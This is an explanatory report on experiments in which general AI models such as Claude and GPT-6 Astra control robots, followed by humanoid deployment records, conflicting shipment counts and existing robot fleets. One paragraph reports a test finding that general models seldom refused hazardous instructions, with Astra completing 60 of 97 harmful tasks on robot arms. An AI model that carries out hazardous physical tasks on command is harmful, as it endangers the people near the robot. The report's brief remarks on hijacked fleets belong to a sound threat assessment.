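The number of people a fleet needs depends on how often its robots make errors they cannot fix. A robot with *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9, performing a step every ten seconds, would need help about 1.9 times an hour. If each rescue took two minutes, one person could look after about 16 robots. A human-maintained fleet could pay people to do this. A self-sustaining fleet would need other robots to do the rescues, and those robots would also make mistakes.

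## Experiments in which general AI models operate robots

General AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, train mainly on text, images and computer code rather than recordings of robots. Three of them still kept up with the specialised policies in RoboColosseum. If a general model could operate any robot that someone connected it to, nobody would have to collect demonstrations for each new job, and an attacker who broke into a robot would not need a roboticist. Most tests so far have been in simulation. The most detailed ones come from Anthropic, which tested its own models alongside its rivals'. Anthropic has an interest in showing that Claude is improving, though it also published many failures.

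### The robot-dog experiments

In August 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude could help beginners program a robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how the company randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without it. Each team had a four-legged Unitree Go2 and one day to make it fetch a beach ball:

- In phase one, the teams steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller.
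- In phase two, they connected their own computers, read data from the robot's camera and laser scanner, and wrote a program for steering it to the ball.
- In phase three, they tried to write a program that would find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. Incorrect advice online led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest of several connection methods, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot found it, walked to it and pushed it around.

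This was a very small experiment. Anthropic's staff also use Claude every day, so losing it may have slowed them down more than it would slow other people.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model that helped the team, could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to a newer model, Opus 4.7, in a sequel also called *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task. The model did the rest. The researchers ran the test three times.

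| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time for all five tasks in the comparison | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball autonomously | No | No | No |

Connecting to unfamiliar hardware took beginners hours in 2025, and by mid-2026 a general model could do it in minutes. But the Go2 is a popular robot with plenty of public documentation, so a more obscure machine might take longer. The robot's own software also controlled the walking, and Claude only had to tell it where to go.

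Fetching the ball was harder because a ball rolls off course, so the operator or program has to notice the error and adjust the next push. The human operators learned to do this by hand after some practice. Claude's program got the robot behind the ball and lined it up with the starting point, but the robot then pushed too clumsily to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that succeeded, so the robot itself was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current versions of Claude could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

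### One model, several ways to control a robot

The robot dog could already walk when Claude was connected to it. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) also tested what general models can do without that help. They tried twelve models from five developers on simple simulated devices, such as a pendulum, and on three simulated robots: the Go2, with 12 degrees of freedom; the Unitree G1 humanoid, with 29; and a fixed arm, with seven. They also ran some informal tests on a real Go2.

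The models controlled these bodies in four ways, although not every body was tested with all four:

- In direct control, the model chooses each motor force or hand movement itself.
- In programmatic control, it writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands.
- In reinforcement learning, it designs the reward and the neural network, trains a policy in simulation and then uses it.
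- In policy control, it gives instructions to a policy that someone else has already trained.

The researchers combined most of the results into one normalised average, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the highest score in the test. The average leaves out navigation with a pretrained walking policy and combines results from pendulums and humanoids, so 0.389 does not mean that the model can do 39 per cent of what a robot operator does. The separate results for Mythos Preview are easier to interpret.

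| Simulated robot | What Mythos Preview controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G1 humanoid | The joints, without a pretrained policy | Never stood up from the ground |
| Go2 quadruped | The joints, through a Python program | Balanced for almost two seconds |
| Go2 quadruped | Speed and direction, through a pretrained walking policy | 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Arm | Hand movements, directly | Completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
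| Arm | Hand movements, with a cursor that measured distance | Completed 32% of a ten-task subset, up from 6% |
| Arm | Whether to accept or change a pretrained policy's movements | Far better than direct control, but worse than that policy alone |

None of the other models stood the humanoid up either, although newer ones were better at keeping it balanced if it started upright. On the arm, the best result for direct control was 5.5 per cent, and several models never completed a task, though newer models reached and grasped objects more often than older ones.

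The cursor was a small red cross that the model could move across the camera image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. The most useful aid for the walking robot was a compass reading in degrees. Depth maps of the whole image made little difference. The models could apparently work out what to do but often lost track of where things were.

The same weakness showed up on the real Go2. No model steered it all the way around a loop of office corridors, because the models missed turns or carried on as if they had turned when they had not. Opus 4.6 walked the robot into a small trash can, and the robot got a leg caught in the can and dragged it for a couple of metres. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection in a glass door for the table it was looking for and sent the robot toward the glass until someone stopped it.

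The arm's pretrained policy, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct, proposed each movement, and the general model could accept, edit or replace it. Every general model did much better this way than when it controlled the arm directly, but MolmoAct did better still on its own. It completed 86 per cent of the tasks alone, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Mythos Preview did worse as a supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it rejected too many good movements. Berman and colleagues say in their summary that the best supervisors close most of the gap, but they report in their detailed results that every model did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone.

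The general models were more useful on three new tasks, none of which MolmoAct could complete. Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them, though each model had only 36 attempts. This suggests that a general model should leave familiar movements to the specialised policy and step in when the policy is failing. Most of the models tested were poor at telling these two situations apart.

### Why a slow model cannot balance a robot

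Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control of the legged robots would require about 83 commands a second. The general models issued 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

The equation for the zero moment point shows what happens to a standing robot during such a wait. Suppose the ZMP stays under the middle of the foot, at *p* = 0, while the body's centre of mass is a small distance *x*₀ in front of it and at rest. The equation then becomes *ẍ* = (*g*/*h*) · *x*, and its solution is

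*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · cosh(*t*/*T*), with *T* = √(*h*/*g*)

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. If the G1's centre of mass is 0.65 m above the ground, *T* is about 0.26 seconds. An error of 1 cm grows by only 0.1 per cent in 12 milliseconds, so a fast controller can easily correct it. If uncorrected, the error reaches 10 cm after 0.77 seconds. That is roughly the distance from the middle of the foot to the toes, so the robot has to take a step or fall. The general model's next command would arrive at least 1.7 seconds too late.

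Berman and colleagues paused the simulator whenever a model was working out its next command for a legged robot or a simple device, because otherwise many tests would have shown only that the models were slow. The results therefore show roughly what the same models could do if they ran much faster. Nobody can pause a real robot in mid-fall, so the direct-control scores for legged robots overstate what these models could do in practice. Even with the pause, the humanoid never stood up, so speed is not the only obstacle.

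The researchers did not pause the simulator for the arm, which is bolted down and can wait safely. This makes the arm results more realistic. Longer reasoning would increase the delay. At high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn, and for most models in most tests the extra reasoning improved results little or not at all.

Smaller models are much faster. *Understanding Robots* compares π0, an early robot policy from Physical Intelligence, with GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026. π0 has 3.3 billion adjustable numbers and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of motion. Astra is estimated to have several trillion, which also makes it far too large to run on a robot's own computer.

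### Leaving balance to a small policy

A general model can leave balance to a small policy on the robot, as a teleoperator does, and decide only every few seconds where the robot should go. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) gives typical speeds for the two fast layers on a G1. A policy chooses target angles for the joints 50 times a second, and a simple controller sets the motor torques 200 times a second:

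τ = *K*ₚ · (*q*\* − *q*) − *K*ₔ · *q̇*

Here *q*\* is the target angle of a joint, *q* its measured angle and *q̇* its speed. The first term pulls the joint toward the target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. Neither calculation has to wait for the general model, so if that model takes four seconds to respond, the robot keeps walking or stands still.

Policies of this kind are widely available for commercial quadrupeds and are also cheap to train for a humanoid. *nanoG1*, an open software project, can train a walking policy for the G1 in 59 seconds on one graphics processor for about $0.17, according to its developer. Even if the true cost were a thousand times higher, it would be small compared with the price of the robot. The slowness of general models therefore does little to prevent anyone from using them to direct walking robots.

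The delay still matters for everything except balance. A robot that walks at 0.5 metres per second and gets a new instruction every four seconds covers two metres between instructions. It could run into a person who steps in front of it unless another fast program detects obstacles. A pretrained policy is also limited to the skills it has learned. The Go2's software could make the robot walk but had no skill for pushing a ball, so Claude had to write that part.

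Better supporting software may make such programs easier to write. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system whose developers include Nvidia's director of robotics. General models controlled robots poorly when they had only low-level commands. CaP-Agent0 also uses low-level commands, but it combines several candidate programs into one. It matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

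### Google DeepMind's planning models

Google DeepMind has built this division of labour into its products. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as a model for "embodied reasoning", meaning that it locates objects, plans the steps of a task and checks whether they succeeded. It leaves the movements to other programs, such as vision-language-action models. The company says it was better than Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, at pointing to objects, counting them and recognising success (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain*). It can also read pressure gauges, which would help a robot inspect an industrial plant.

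Its successor, ER 2, followed on 30 July. Google DeepMind (2026) says the new model plans tasks lasting several minutes and lets robots work as a team. A separate model moves a humanoid's whole body, including its feet and fingers, and a smaller one can run on the robot itself. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, company engineers Hansen and Xu (2026) stress that a robot must also reason fast enough to keep up with events around it.

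This arrangement differs from Anthropic's test with MolmoAct, in which the general model reviewed every small movement. A planner that hands over a whole step and then checks the result has fewer chances to disrupt a good movement, but it may detect a mistake later.

However, DeepMind's models do not show what an AI system can do without robot training. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the ER model needs fine-tuning for robotics, and asks whether general models could get comparable results without it.

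### Stronger general models in late 2026

Anthropic's July results for robot arms were out of date within two months. Robocurve, a company that independently tests robot models, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 put a block into a bowl in 5 per cent of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 95 per cent, according to Understanding Robots. Astra itself specified the gripper's positions, without a robot policy to propose them. Robocurve also found that general models seldom refused hazardous instructions, and that Astra completed 60 of the 97 hazardous tasks it attempted, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. MolmoAct2, a specialised model, completed 6 of 71.

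These models are still very slow. In another Robocurve test, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to get a block into a bowl covered with a piece of paper. A specialised model took seven seconds.

Better control software can save much of that time. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, which took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost an average of $164 each. Robocurve then let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all ten attempts, which took a median of four minutes and cost an average of about $13 each. Changing the controls also made a large difference to what the same model could do in Anthropic's tests.

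*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found a similar effect on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a difficult object-selection test when it worked from what the robot saw, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose ready-made motions from written descriptions, it succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at an easier test. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells data and evaluations to AI developers, and nobody seems to have repeated the test.

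Astra also briefly led the simulated part of the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* shows that this lead depended on the mix of tasks. Astra did very well on tasks where the reasoning was the hard part, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It did badly at precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models were stronger.

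Navigation has improved less evenly. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes tests in which models had to program a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. The company Andon Labs ran the tests, consulting Anthropic on their design but not giving it access to them. In simulation, Claude Fable 5 matched reference programs, which people had written with AI help, on four of the five parts of the job in its best runs, but on only three on average. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference program did. But it could not get from room to room because its map of the office was wrong, and it once flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

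*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, an independent test published by Artificial Analysis on 25 November 2026, provides the clearest evidence about humanoids. Nine general models wrote programs to direct a simulated G1 humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep its notes and code. It then had ten scored attempts per task, in rooms it had not seen.

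In November, all nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing any packages. In July, no model had managed to make the same type of robot stand up. The November models were newer, but most of the difference is probably because they no longer had to handle balance.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano. With partial credit, it scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Handling ordinary objects remained very difficult. The nine models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without using its fingers, according to Laurente-Ticong.

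Longer jobs were harder still. LADDER, a test by Nvidia and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, includes tasks with eight to ten actions in a row. The best general models completed about a third of these, according to Fakti's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. If the actions were independent and every error was final, each action would have succeeded 87 to 90 per cent of the time. A leading specialised model could move one object but almost never completed five or more actions.

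Another simulated test, Robots' Last Exam, shows how much harder jobs become when a model has to control a robot's body. Each of its 16 jobs, set in places such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories, takes many steps. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them using free-floating grippers, the most of any model, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. All nine models failed every job when they had to use a two-armed robot, whose joints limited where its hands could go.

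## Robots at work: deployment records and shipment counts

Work records from factories, warehouses and homes are better evidence of a robot's reliability than most tests, because they cover months of use rather than minutes or hours. To be useful, though, they must show how often people had to step in. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) advises buyers to ask a maker how many robots its customers actually use, how many hours pass between unplanned interventions, and what share of a shift the robot completes without teleoperation. Humanoid makers rarely publish any of these figures.

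### Figure's humanoids at BMW

The best-documented case is an eleven-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which ended in 2025. Figure AI's second humanoid, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial arms welded them. The humanoid had to place each part within 5 mm of the right position. The company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours, handled more than 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars.

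Figure 02 loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, it averaged 72 parts, or 24 cycles, an hour. The job allowed 84 seconds per cycle, so a robot working at that pace without a break would complete almost 43 cycles an hour. Figure 02's average was 56 per cent of that. Stops or slowdowns on the welding line could explain the difference, but Figure does not say how long the robot spent waiting.

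The pilot was also smaller than it sounds from the headline numbers. The 1,250 hours amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a robot only practised outside production hours until some time in March 2025. A single robot then began doing the same limited chore in live production. In February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had already described a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker.

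Figure aimed for correct placement in more than 99 per cent of cycles and for no interventions, but it published neither result. Meeting both targets is hard because, at 24 cycles an hour, a 99 per cent success rate leaves two or three failed cycles in every ten-hour shift, and a person has to step in each time the robot can't correct the error. Figure did report that the part that failed most often was the forearm, which has to fit three degrees of freedom into a tight space and is hard to keep cool. For its next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

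BMW evidently wanted to continue. Torka, writing for BMW in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, calls the pilot successful and describes a new job in which Figure 03 will pick unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley for the assembly line. That is harder than the first job if the parts lie at odd angles. The announcement gives neither failure rates nor the number of robots BMW will use.

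Figure also live-streamed some of its robots' shifts in 2026. Viewers of an uncut stream can count the errors and pauses, although they cannot see whether someone off camera is controlling the robots.

### Digit, Optimus and factories in China

Agility's Digit, which carries containers in warehouses, has worked far longer, with more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to Interesting Engineering's July 2026 report. That is about as much as 32 people work in a year, at 2,000 hours each. The report estimates that 40 to 150 Digits are in commercial or pilot service, with a best estimate of 75, which would mean roughly 870 hours per robot. It doesn't include the number of interventions or the hours Digits spent waiting for containers.

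Tesla has disclosed much less about its Optimus humanoid. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. On 22 July 2026, Tesla told shareholders that it was still installing its first production lines for the robot and would "start production soon". Interesting Engineering reported that Tesla had not confirmed any robots from the new lines, and cited an estimate of a few hundred earlier machines.

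Outside estimates of Tesla's 2025 output conflict. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint credited Tesla with nearly 5 per cent of that year's installations, or just under 800 robots. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports that another firm, Omdia, put Tesla among the makers that shipped 150 to 500 each. Tesla has mostly kept Optimus for its own use, so the firms may disagree about whether to count robots that a maker keeps. Tesla has published no record of tasks, hours and interventions comparable to Figure's.

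Chinese makers name more factory customers. Counterpoint Research (2026) describes groups of AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts. The robots load and unload machines and do some assembly. UBTech sells mainly to car and electronics factories and has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. The institute X-Humanoid told Tao and Zhang that its humanoids inspect electrical cabinets in several provinces in work with the power company State Grid.

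None of these accounts includes figures for hours worked, output or human interventions. The closest thing to a performance figure from a Chinese factory is still CATL's claim of 99 per cent reliability at plugging in battery cables. A customer's name shows that a factory has let the robots in, but not whether it is testing one robot or running a hundred on full shifts.

IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a Counterpoint director described factory and warehouse humanoids as still at the proof-of-concept stage. He expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Deployments in shops and theme parks are further along. Galbot's robot pharmacies, a joint project with the delivery company Meituan, have moved from a pilot to everyday operation. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year.

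### Home robots and the people behind them

Makers of home robots are more open about the robots' reliance on people. When 1X launched NEO in October 2025, it said that its staff could steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO at the time found that a 1X employee steered it through every chore she saw. More than a year later, it is still unclear what share of NEO's work people do remotely. Interesting Engineering reports more than 10,000 pre-orders and a factory designed to build about 10,000 robots a year, but it found no independent confirmation of how many NEOs had reached customers.

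A cleaning service in Beijing sends out a human cleaner with a robot whose mechanical arms can organise shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags. One customer interviewed in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) found the robot "amazing" but not very efficient and too big for a small house. A service like this cannot save much labour yet, but it puts a robot into many different homes, where makers most need to collect training data.

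### Shipment counts

Makers publish little about the work their robots do, so most public figures are for shipments. For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids, according to TechNode, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts 16,000 installations. The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026).

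The counts for the first half of 2026 are further apart. They come from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, Counterpoint, IDC, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan and two Chinese industry bodies. TechNode (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's count, while Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) give IDC's. World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) gives Frost & Sullivan's, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the count from China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. A dash marks a missing figure.

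| Who counted | Humanoids, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | About 8,400 | About 5,900 | World |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 | World, including wheeled bases |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | World, including partly human-like machines |
| Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | – | – | Chinese makers |
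| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | – | – | World |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 | – | – | China |

Part of the disagreement is about which machines are humanoids. AgiBot sells robots with a human-like torso on wheels, and Unitree has complained for months about rivals who count such machines as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Unitree has an interest in excluding them, because it would probably lead a ranking of two-legged robots. IDC's category is broad, covering machines of human-like or partly human-like design (Tarre, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, 2026).

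Counts also differ depending on whether they cover robots ordered, built or delivered. Unitree made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 but delivered only a little over 5,500 to end customers, according to its *Klarstellung zu Unitrees Verkaufszahlen 2025* (2026). IDC estimated that makers had taken more than 35,000 orders by the end of 2025, about twice the number of robots they shipped that year. Figure had built about 350 Figure 03s by April 2026, according to Interesting Engineering, but IDC counted only dozens of shipments from the company in the first half of that year.

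Some counts exclude certain buyers or uses. The International Federation of Robotics published its first humanoid count in 2026 and found only about 7,000 sales for 2025. According to Ekonomim's *Endüstriyel robotlara yoğun talep* (2026), this count covers industry and professional services but not consumer, military or medical robots. Morgan Stanley's figures for China, as reported by Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), include only external sales, so they leave out a maker's prototypes, pre-order trials and internal use.

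"China's share" can also mean two things. In IDC's data, Chinese customers bought 78 per cent of the humanoids, or just over 19,000, while Chinese companies made more than 95 per cent. The number bought by Chinese customers is almost the same as Smart Analytics Global's total for the whole world, so the two estimates are easy to confuse.

Differing definitions cannot fully explain why Counterpoint counts 40 per cent more Unitree robots than IDC does for the same six months, because Unitree sells mostly a single two-legged model. At least one count must be far wrong, and Unitree's own production suggests that the higher one is closer. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Subtracting the 6,500 from 2025 and an assumed 1,500 from earlier years leaves about 10,000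 in the first seven and a half months of 2026, or about 8,000 per half-year.

The total of more than 40,000 is the hardest to believe. Even by Counterpoint's generous figures, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped only about 17,000. Smaller Chinese makers would have had to ship another 23,000, but the next three on Counterpoint's list shipped fewer than 3,000 combined. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, though. Tao and Zhang's article on the count also gives no definition, and a wide one might include toys, research kits or robots that never left their makers.

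A range of 19,000 to 25,000 is more plausible, because all three research firms behind it break their totals down by maker. Their growth rates also imply similar totals for the first half of 2025, between 4,700 and 5,500 humanoids, so by each firm's count shipments rose about four- or fivefold in a year.

According to Counterpoint, makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids between July and September 2026, about 45 per cent more than in an average quarter of the first half. That brought the nine-month total to over 38,000. UBTech's share rose from 4.4 per cent in the first half (roughly 1,000 robots) to 19.8 per cent in the third quarter (about 3,200). IT Home attributes the increase largely to a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. AgiBot, which had built its 10,000th robot by the end of March, reported its 20,000th by September, according to Global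 Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

### What buyers do with humanoids

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint appear to disagree about how buyers use these robots. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 to "industrial and commercial applications", up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. Counterpoint assigns more than 60 per cent to entertainment, data production and research. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's exact shares, and the last column shows how many of 22,000 robots each share represents.

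| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guides and other services | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| Remainder | 2.7% | 600 |

The two firms may appear to contradict each other only because they label uses differently. Renting out a robot to dance at a shopping centre is a commercial application, and Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, services, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3 per cent, very close to Smart Analytics Global's figure. This is a guess, since the statement from Smart Analytics Global's founder in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) does not define the category.

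The label is easy to misread, though. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) puts the 70 per cent figure under the heading of robots "moving into the workplace", next to a mention of manufacturing, logistics and warehousing. But by Counterpoint's count, fewer than 18 per cent of the humanoids went to factories and warehouses.

Other evidence favours Counterpoint's picture. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Chan that most humanoids are still for show and cope badly with messy, unpredictable places. Unitree's share prospectus, in which false statements have legal consequences, shows that 70 to 74 per cent of its humanoids in 2025 went to universities and research institutions, and only about 9 per cent to real industrial uses. Unitree sells unusually well to researchers, so its customers are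 not typical of the whole market.

In China's government-backed "robot schools" and similar company-run centres, people typically teleoperate robots to record training data. These robots work full shifts, but they add to the demand for human labour. According to the International Federation of Robotics, many humanoids in 2025 were likewise gathering data and not yet doing productive work.

State-owned enterprises placed many of the Chinese orders in 2025, for places such as power plants and data centres or for entertainment, according to Morgan Stanley. A state enterprise may buy a humanoid to support national policy, so its order is weaker evidence of usefulness than a repeat order from a private warehouse. China's government warned that year of a possible bubble, and Chibo Tang, an investor in robotics companies, told Chan that the uses were still very limited. But Frost & Sullivan found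 that revenue from production jobs was growing faster than revenue from shows, research or data collection, which suggests some shift toward work.

Shipments overstate the number of working robots several times over. About 3,900 of the 22,000 humanoids Counterpoint counted went to factories and warehouses, and many of those were being tested. Nobody publishes how many robots have since broken, gone into storage or been returned to their makers, as the Figure 02s were. For a human-maintained fleet, only robots that do useful work for long hours count. A hijacker could also use other humanoids, such as those that greet museum visitors, because they can still walk into people.

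### What humanoids cost

List prices vary more than fifteenfold. Unitree launched its small R1 at $5,900 in July 2025, when its larger H1 cost $90,000, according to Research and Markets' *Humanoid Robots Global Market Report 2026-2040* (2025). Chan reports prices of $26,600 for a basic full-sized humanoid from EngineAI and about $99,000 for the MATRIX-3, whose maker had orders for about 1,000 but had built only a few hundred.

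IDC's average revenue per robot was $37,000 in the first half of 2025 and $29,600 in the first half of 2026 ($740 million divided by 25,000 robots). IDC's figures for all of 2025, $440 million and 18,000 robots, give an average of only $24,400. If IDC did not change its method, the average fell to about $20,000 in the second half of 2025 and then rose by almost half. The most likely reason is a change in the mix of robots. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, and a few hundred more large machines can change the average a lot.

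Other firms' averages differ just as much. Morgan Stanley gives $46,000 for 2025. Frost & Sullivan's figures for early 2026 work out to $15,000 per robot, because they include more robots and less revenue than IDC's. With an average that low, the count probably includes many small robots.

Price alone is no longer a serious barrier for a robot that can do the job. A $29,600 humanoid that lasted two years and worked 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, would cost about $3 per hour. If it worked at half a person's speed, it would cost about $6 to do what a person does in an hour. The buyer would also have to pay for electricity, repairs and staff to help the robot when it gets stuck. A report by the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls Chinese humanoids "far too expensive for widespread deployment". This is fair for robots that do little useful work, because their cost per useful hour can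 be very high even if the list price is low.

### Fleets that already exist

Humanoids are a tiny share of the robots at work today. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). *Robotics Advances, Leaders Take Center Stage* (Black Engineer, 2026) reports that China alone installed 354,000. Even IDC's count of 18,000 humanoids equals only 3 per cent of the worldwide total for industrial robots. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

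The table compares several existing fleets. Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 humanoids. The numbers for warehouse robots, vehicles and delivery robots come from 2025 company announcements and filings, so those fleets have probably grown since.

| Fleet | Size | What the robots do |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, all makers | 5 million in operation at the end of 2025 | Weld, paint, lift and assemble, mostly from fixed positions and by script |
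| Amazon's warehouse robots | 1 million by July 2025 | Mostly carry shelves, packages and carts inside warehouses |
| Humanoids, all makers | About 54,000 shipped from January 2025 to September 2026 | Mostly perform, collect data or serve in research |
| Industrial quadrupeds, all makers | Over 19,000 installed in the first half of 2026 | Inspect power equipment and factories, help firefighters |
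| Waymo's driverless cars | Over 3,000 in December 2025 | Carry passengers on public roads |
| Starship's delivery robots | Over 2,700 in October 2025 | Carry food and parcels on pavements |
| Driverless haul trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu | Over 600 from each maker by 2025 | Carry ore and rock in mines |

The figure for quadrupeds comes from IDC, as reported by Ekonomim, and excludes education, research and household use. Nearly five times as many quadrupeds as humanoids therefore went into industrial or public-sector jobs in those six months. In most of these jobs, such as reading gauges or looking for hot spots, the robot walks somewhere and points a sensor. Quadrupeds were probably deployed first because this work doesn't require hands.

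Amazon has roughly 18 robots for every humanoid in the table, and it directs all of them itself. In 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates their routes and, by Amazon's account, cuts their travel time by 10 per cent. No humanoid maker comes near this scale of central dispatch. But most of these robots are low platforms that drive across flat floors Amazon designed for them, and would be of little use outside.

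The haul trucks are few, but one that weighs 400 tonnes loaded and travels at 40 km/h has about 25 million joules of kinetic energy, some 30,000 times as much as a falling Atlas. They work in remote mines that keep people away from the trucks' routes.

All the fleets in the table depend on people for cleaning, repairs and unusual situations, and none could switch to a very different job. The size of a fleet is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be if someone hijacked it. Amazon's million robots are confined to warehouses, while Waymo's few thousand cars drive through crowded cities every day.

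## Connected robots: shared control, common failures and security

The harm an intruder could do with a fleet depends partly on which decisions each robot makes itself and which it leaves to a server or a remote operator.

### How operators run a warehouse fleet and a robotaxi fleet

A server makes most of the decisions for Amazon's shelf-carrying robots. Their basic design comes from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. When a customer orders a toothbrush, the server chooses a shelf that holds one, a free robot to fetch the shelf, and a workstation where someone will pick out the toothbrush. The robot reads markers on the floor to find its position. It must reserve each stretch of floor before it drives there, which prevents collisions. Its own computer controls the motors and stops the robot for obstacles.

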